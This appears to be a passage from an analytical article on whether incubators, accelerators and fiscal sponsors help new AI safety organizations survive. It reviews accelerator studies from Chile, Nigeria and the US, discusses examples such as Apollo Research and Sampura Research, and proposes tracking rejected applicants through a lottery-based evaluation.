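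The sponsor's own figures suggest that these projects were well funded by the standards of a first grant. From 2022 to the end of 2023, the program spent $5.1 million in direct costs on 11 projects, an average of about $464,000 each. It added 71 people to the projects' staffs, or six to seven per project, and recruited 42 of them itself. A team of two with $150,000 would have been one of the smaller groups, so the success of Apollo and Epoch is not good evidence that such a team would do as well.

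Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, started in May 2023 under Rethink Priorities. Apollo announced on January 20, 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation, according to Luthien, which used Apollo as a model for its own conversion. Apollo had told its funders since 2023 that it might do this.

Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at the market price. The nonprofit would continue with field-building work, although Apollo hadn't yet settled the details. Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on the company's board for independent directors who would look after the mission. They could raise objections, but on a board of six, the other four directors could outvote them.

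Luthien announced the same change as Apollo at almost the same time, with a similar plan for its board, and seems to have closed within months. The legal form didn't decide either outcome. Apollo had operated for more than two and a half years with a major foundation's backing before it converted, while Luthien was about a year old and converted partly to qualify for an accelerator.

QURI, which builds software and does research to improve forecasting, moved in the opposite direction from the other three. It was already independent when it joined Rethink Priorities, so it would be wrong to count it as a failure if it never leaves. A sponsor that reports how many projects have spun out is measuring independence, which Apollo wanted but QURI had deliberately given up.

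## Would they have survived without the help?

Apollo Research outgrew its sponsor, and Luthien closed about 17 months after leaving its incubator. Neither outcome shows how much the help mattered, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers have to estimate that from similar organizations that didn't get the help.

### Eight survivors out of eleven

Suppose an incubator reports that 8 of its 11 graduates, or 73%, are still operating after two years. With so few graduates, luck can change that rate a lot. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of long-run survival rates that fit this result, runs from about 43% to 90%.

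Suppose half of the similar applicants who narrowly missed a place are still operating. Then about 5.5 of the 11 graduates would have survived without the incubator, so it has added about 2.5 organizations, not 8.

If the program cost $635,000, Catalyze's original budget, it spent about $79,000 per surviving organization, but $254,000 per additional survivor, meaning one that would have closed without the program. That could still be good value for a very good research group. At the bottom of the interval, 43%, only 4.7 of the 11 organizations would survive, slightly fewer than expected without the incubator.

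Graduates of these programs often had an advantage before they joined. Programs pick applicants who already look strong, as Catalyze did with TamperSec, and the most capable founders tend to pick the programs with the best reputations. Economists call this two-sided process "sorting."

Funders may also treat admission as a sign of quality. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* makes a similar point about charities, where a very large gift or a government grant can signal the recipient's quality to other donors. If a funder backs a team because an incubator admitted it, the admission helped the team survive without making it any better, and would have done so even if the incubator had run no workshops.

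Survival isn't always a good result, since a service can keep weak organizations open. An incubator that persuades three weak teams to stop after two months saves the founders a year but lowers the survival rate of the teams it supports.

### Applicants who almost got in

One way to account for sorting is to compare participants with those who were nearly accepted. Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019) did this in *Do Accelerators Work?*, using confidential data from a set of top accelerators. In three of the four cohorts they studied, participating companies raised 47% to 171% more money over the next two to three years than companies the accelerators had "almost accepted". But some accelerators had no effect, and some made certain outcomes worse.

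Most of the accelerators chose companies by overall judgment instead of a score, so the accepted companies may have had strengths that don't appear in the data. But the interviews lasted only 10 to 30 minutes, and the accelerators did much less checking than an ordinary investor would, so they can't have known much more about the companies they accepted than about those they narrowly rejected.

Hallen and colleagues think learning explains much of the effect. From 70 interviews, they concluded that founders benefited from consulting many mentors, customers and other founders in quick succession, which widened the options they considered and steered them away from bad ones. Even experienced founders gained. Participants also put in more effort, for example by quitting their outside jobs, which could also explain part of the effect.

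More money doesn't necessarily help more companies survive. *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* compares about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that didn't attend one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money by then. The paper attributes this to accelerators giving founders a realistic idea of their chances sooner, so those with poor prospects stop before they spend much. A second comparison, with rejected applicants, supports this explanation. A funder who judged these accelerators by survival alone would have counted the early closures against them, even though helping founders with poor prospects stop early was one of the most useful things they did.

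The broadest and least favorable evidence comes from *Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026), which linked about 750,000 US startups to 329 accelerators. It used a method from education economics that tries to separate a teacher's contribution from the ability of the pupils. Better startups were more likely to join accelerators and to get into the better ones. After adjusting for this, the paper found that most accelerators left their startups worse off than if they had not joined one, while a small group produced large gains. NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value* puts the harmful share at 60–80% and suggests that programs can distract founders and push them toward short-term goals.

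Hegde founded Endless Frontier Labs, which NYU Stern lists among the high performers, so the ranking of individual programs calls for some caution. His interest in that program doesn't explain why most of the others did badly. A statistical adjustment can also miss traits that no database records, such as how well the founders get on. But programs normally look better than they are because stronger startups join them, so any such sorting that the adjustment missed would mean the programs' true effects are worse than estimated.

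### Cash, offices and a few hours of school in Chile

Accelerators combine several kinds of help, and a founder may want to know which of them work. Start-Up Chile, a government program that brings young companies to Santiago for six months, makes it possible to separate the effects of some of these. Every participant gets space in a shared office and about $40,000 without giving up equity. After two months, participants can compete for a place in a smaller "entrepreneurship school".

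Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied 3,258 applicants to the program, 616 of whom took part. Outside judges ranked the applicants, and the program usually had room for the top 100 in each round. A company ranked 99th is probably about as good as one ranked 102nd, so a sudden difference in results at the cutoff is likely to come from the program. Comparing companies just above and below a cutoff in this way is called a regression discontinuity design.

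Participants were 5.6% more likely than rejected applicants to raise money afterward. But when the researchers compared companies just above and just below the cutoff, they found no reliable effect of the cash and office on fundraising, staff numbers or survival. The difference between the two results could be because the program picked companies that were already more likely to raise money. However, ranking above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points, because the program made exceptions and some winners declined. The estimates were therefore imprecise and varied between versions of the analysis. The cash may have had a modest effect that this design couldn't detect.

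The school did better. It admitted 59 of the 276 competitors, with its own informal cutoff of 3.6 for a five-minute pitch. For companies near that line, the school increased the chance of further funding by 21%, the average amount raised from about $37,000 to $112,000, and average staff from 0.9 to 1.8. It had no effect on survival. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee suggest that stubborn founders can keep a company alive without help, but need more skill to make it grow.

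These results are promising, but the effects on staff and on the chance of funding were already weak by the usual statistical standards, and leaving out a single company could weaken them further. It's also unclear how much the school taught anyone. Participants got a 30-minute meeting each month to set goals and report progress, introductions to prominent visitors, and publicity on the program's website. The few hours of meetings could have made founders more disciplined, or investors could simply have noticed who was on the website, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board at the time, but the study found no measurable effect from the program's cash and offices, which makes bias in the program's favor less likely.

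### A lottery in Nigeria

A lottery gives cleaner evidence than any cutoff, and Nigeria's government held a large one. In 2011 it invited young people to submit plans for starting or expanding a business, and almost 24,000 applied. The organizers invited the best 6,000 to a four-day course and then scored their detailed plans. The top plans won outright. Another 1,841 semifinalists from the middle of the ranking entered a lottery, in which 729 won about $50,000 each and the other 1,112 got nothing.

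McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, followed both groups. Three years after applying, 54% of the unlucky applicants who had wanted to start a business were running one, compared with about 91% of the winners. Among applicants who already had a business, 76% of the unlucky ones and about 95% of the winners were still operating. Winners were also much more likely to employ ten or more people.

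A grant can keep an organization open for as long as the money lasts, so survival during that time is weak evidence of a lasting effect. McKenzie's three-year survey took place 12 to 18 months after the last payments. A later survey, three years after the last payments and during an economic crisis, still found significant but smaller effects. *Long-term impacts of winning a Business Plan Competition*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a further project to track the same firms.

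The trial also contains a real example of the eight-of-eleven problem. Lottery winners employed 6,858 people after three years, but McKenzie estimates that 3,579 of those jobs existed because of the grants and that the rest would have existed anyway. Of the would-be founders who lost the lottery, 83% were in work of some kind.

Teaching had no measurable effect on whether people later ran a business or employed anyone. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, a summary of the same research, reports this result from a comparison of 823 people just above and below the cutoff for the course. Winners also reported no more mentors or business contacts than losers, so the benefit seems to have come from the money itself.

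Charities may respond to grants in a similar way. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2013) looks at UK charities that had applied for lottery funding and received the same score on the formal criteria. Officials broke these ties on other grounds, probably unrelated to quality, so the choice of winners was close to random. Grants helped smaller charities last longer and even brought in other income. A working-paper version adds that the benefits can persist for several years and may be greater when the grant is seed funding.

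| Study | What people received | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee | Cash and office space | None found |
| Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee | Cash, office space and the school | None found |
| *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* | An accelerator program | Earlier and more frequent closure |
| McKenzie | A grant to start a business | From 54% to about 91% operating after three years |
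| McKenzie | A grant to expand a business | From 76% to about 95% operating after three years |
| Innovations for Poverty Action | A four-day course | None found |
| Andreoni and colleagues | A lottery grant to a small charity | Longer life |

### Why cash worked in one place and not the other

The Chilean and Nigerian grants were similar in dollars but very different in what they could buy. The Nigerian firms paid recent hires about $143 a month on average, so $50,000 would have covered one such worker for 29 years. A US research group that pays $70,000 a year would need about $2 million to employ one person for that long. Start-Up Chile's $40,000 went to founders from around the world, many of whom could raise money elsewhere if they didn't get the grant.

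AI safety is closer to Chile on this point. The imaginary team from the first section spends $15,000 a month, so $50,000 would fund it for a little over three months. The Nigerian result is good evidence that talented people sometimes fail only for lack of money, but weak evidence that a small stipend would save an AI safety group.

Programs can probably tell serious applicants from hopeless ones, but both studies suggest they are bad at ranking the serious ones. In Chile, pitch scores did little to predict which companies would do well. In Nigeria, semifinalists with lower scores did just as well with their grants as those with higher scores. If incubators are no better at ranking, they lose little by choosing among their finalists at random, and the finalists they reject are a fair comparison group for the ones they accept.

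### Fifty charities launched

Catalyze modeled itself on Charity Entrepreneurship, so that program's record is more relevant here than a contest for Nigerian businesses. Ambitious Impact, the nonprofit that runs the program, says it has launched more than 50 charities. That is an impressive number for an incubator, but it is self-reported and covers only launches. A funder would also want to know how many of those charities have closed, and how much the others have raised from donors unconnected to the program.

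In one recent cohort, Ambitious Impact accepted only applicants who didn't already have their own idea for a global health charity. Its next cohort, which starts in February 2027 and covers only animal welfare, will give founders a choice of problems that its researchers have identified, then eight weeks of training, a co-founder and a seed grant. Someone who arrives with no idea and no co-founder would almost certainly not have started the resulting charity alone, so the program can fairly claim to have caused it to exist. It is harder to know what the founders would have done instead, since people who can run a good charity can usually do other useful things.

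The success of those charities would be only limited evidence about AI safety incubators. Ambitious Impact's research team was reviewing more than 100 candidate problems for the 2027 cohort, looking for ones where funders already want a solution, while Catalyze relied on its researchers to bring their own ideas. If good problem selection explains much of Ambitious Impact's success, an incubator that copies only the co-founder matching and the workshops will do less well.

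### What a sponsor adds

None of these studies tests fiscal sponsorship, and results about grants don't carry over to it because a sponsor doesn't supply the money. How much a sponsor contributes depends mostly on the team's next-best option. A sponsor makes the whole grant possible if the funder can pay only a charity and no other sponsor would take the team, but it saves the team only a week if another sponsor would have agreed a week later.

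Founders would sound about equally grateful whether or not their projects would have survived without the help. Rethink Priorities could find out more by contacting people whose projects it didn't take on. If most of the serious applicants found another sponsor within a couple of months, then any one sponsor is fairly easy to replace, even though sponsorship as a whole may be essential.

### Few funders and hardly any customers

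A startup leaving an accelerator can approach hundreds of investors, but an AI safety nonprofit has perhaps a dozen serious funding options. A grant to one team may therefore leave less money for another.

Suppose ten graduates of an incubator and ten similar teams that it turned away all apply to a funder with enough money for ten grants. Without the incubator, each group would have won five. With it, the graduates write better applications and win seven, which leaves three for the others. The graduates are then four grants ahead, but the incubator has gained them only two. The total is still ten, so the field benefits only to the extent that the better applications helped the funder choose better teams.

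How often this happens depends on whether money or credible teams are in shorter supply. When funders have more good applicants than money, a service mostly changes which applicants get funded. A service that produces one more credible team does add an organization if funders have money but can't find enough teams they trust. EA Funds believes the field is heading for this second situation. If the AI companies' new shareholders give as much as Berger hopes, the case for incubators will get stronger even if the incubators themselves don't improve.

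Accelerators seem to help weak companies close early, partly because founders hear a lot of blunt opinions in three months. A company also learns eventually from poor sales that nobody wants its product. An AI safety research group has no customers, so it may get only a polite, unexplained rejection from a funder and carry on. Incubators could do more here than accelerators do by paying a few skeptical researchers to read each team's plan and say whether they would want the results, although an incubator that advertises its survival rate has a reason not to ask them.

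The accelerator studies apply better to companies like the ones Seldon backs, which have products to sell and seek investment. But the studies measure money, staff, web traffic and survival, not whether a company did anything good for the world, and that benefit is the reason to fund an AI safety program.

### Sampura Research went straight to the funder

Some founders may not need any of these services. Rishub Jain worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until May 2026, then started Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to combine human and AI judgment to catch unsafe behavior in AI systems. According to NDTV Profit, Jain and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, have raised $6.5 million and have pledges for another $4.2 million. That is about 20 times as much as Catalyze reported for its three early examples combined.

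NDTV Profit doesn't mention an incubator, an accelerator or a fiscal sponsor. An incubator seems unlikely, since Jain already had a co-founder he knew from Google and a funder who wanted to talk to him. A fiscal sponsor is harder to rule out, because a new nonprofit could easily have used one while it waited for charity status, and a newspaper would have had little reason to report it.

Jain got help with his plans from the funder. He had asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, and Jake Mendel, a program officer there, encouraged him to return with something more ambitious. A good incubator would give much the same advice. Mendel's advice cost Jain nothing, and Mendel could also help him get the money.

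Sampura shows why a graduate's success can be misleading evidence that a program helped. If Jain had first spent three months in an incubator, most readers would give it some of the credit for his $6.5 million, though his years at DeepMind would be the better explanation. Still, Hallen and colleagues found that experienced founders did benefit from accelerators, and an incubator might have helped Jain avoid some mistakes that nobody will notice for another year. Founders without his record also can't count on a program officer asking for a bigger proposal.

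### Following the near misses

AI safety programs could test their effect without much trouble by tracking the applicants they already reject. Researchers have done this on a much larger scale. *A Rocket or a Runway?*, a report on startup accelerators, uses data on 2,599 ventures that applied to 212 programs, including many that never took part in one.

Each program would first rank its applicants as usual and admit the clear favorites. It would then draw lots to fill five more places from the ten applicants closest to the cutoff, so it wouldn't risk losing its best applicants. Nigeria's organizers did much the same. A program that refused to use a lottery could record its ranking before making offers, and a researcher could then compare the applicants on either side of the cutoff.

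One incubator is too small to run this study alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 73% and 50% survival, a study needs about 70 teams in each group. If four programs each ran two rounds a year, with ten teams in each round's lottery, they would reach 140 teams in under two years. If enrollment began in early 2027, the last teams would reach their two-year mark around the end of 2030. An effect as large as the one on new businesses in Nigeria could be detected with only about 21 teams in each group.

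The hardest part would be getting rejected applicants to answer. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee surveyed all of Start-Up Chile's applicants, and 9% replied. When the program later surveyed only its participants, 72% replied. The AI safety programs should therefore ask for consent on the application form, pay people for each reply, and check public records for anyone who doesn't respond. Someone outside the programs should run the survey, since most rejected applicants would probably rather not report their progress to the incubator that turned them down.

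The surveys should follow people as well as organizations. A rejected applicant who takes a research job at METR may be doing more for AI safety than an admitted one who spends two years fundraising, but a count of surviving organizations would include only the second as a success. At one, two and three years, the researchers could record what each person works on, who pays for it, and how many months of funding their organization has left. A panel of experts could rate a sample of each group's work without knowing who had been through a program. The researchers should also ask the main funders which applicants they would have supported if the graduates hadn't applied, to find out how many grants would otherwise have gone to someone else.

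Programs have little reason to volunteer for a study that might show they don't work. Their funders could make participation a condition of the next grant. In the meantime, Catalyze could write to the 20 people it came closest to accepting in 2024 and ask what they are doing now.
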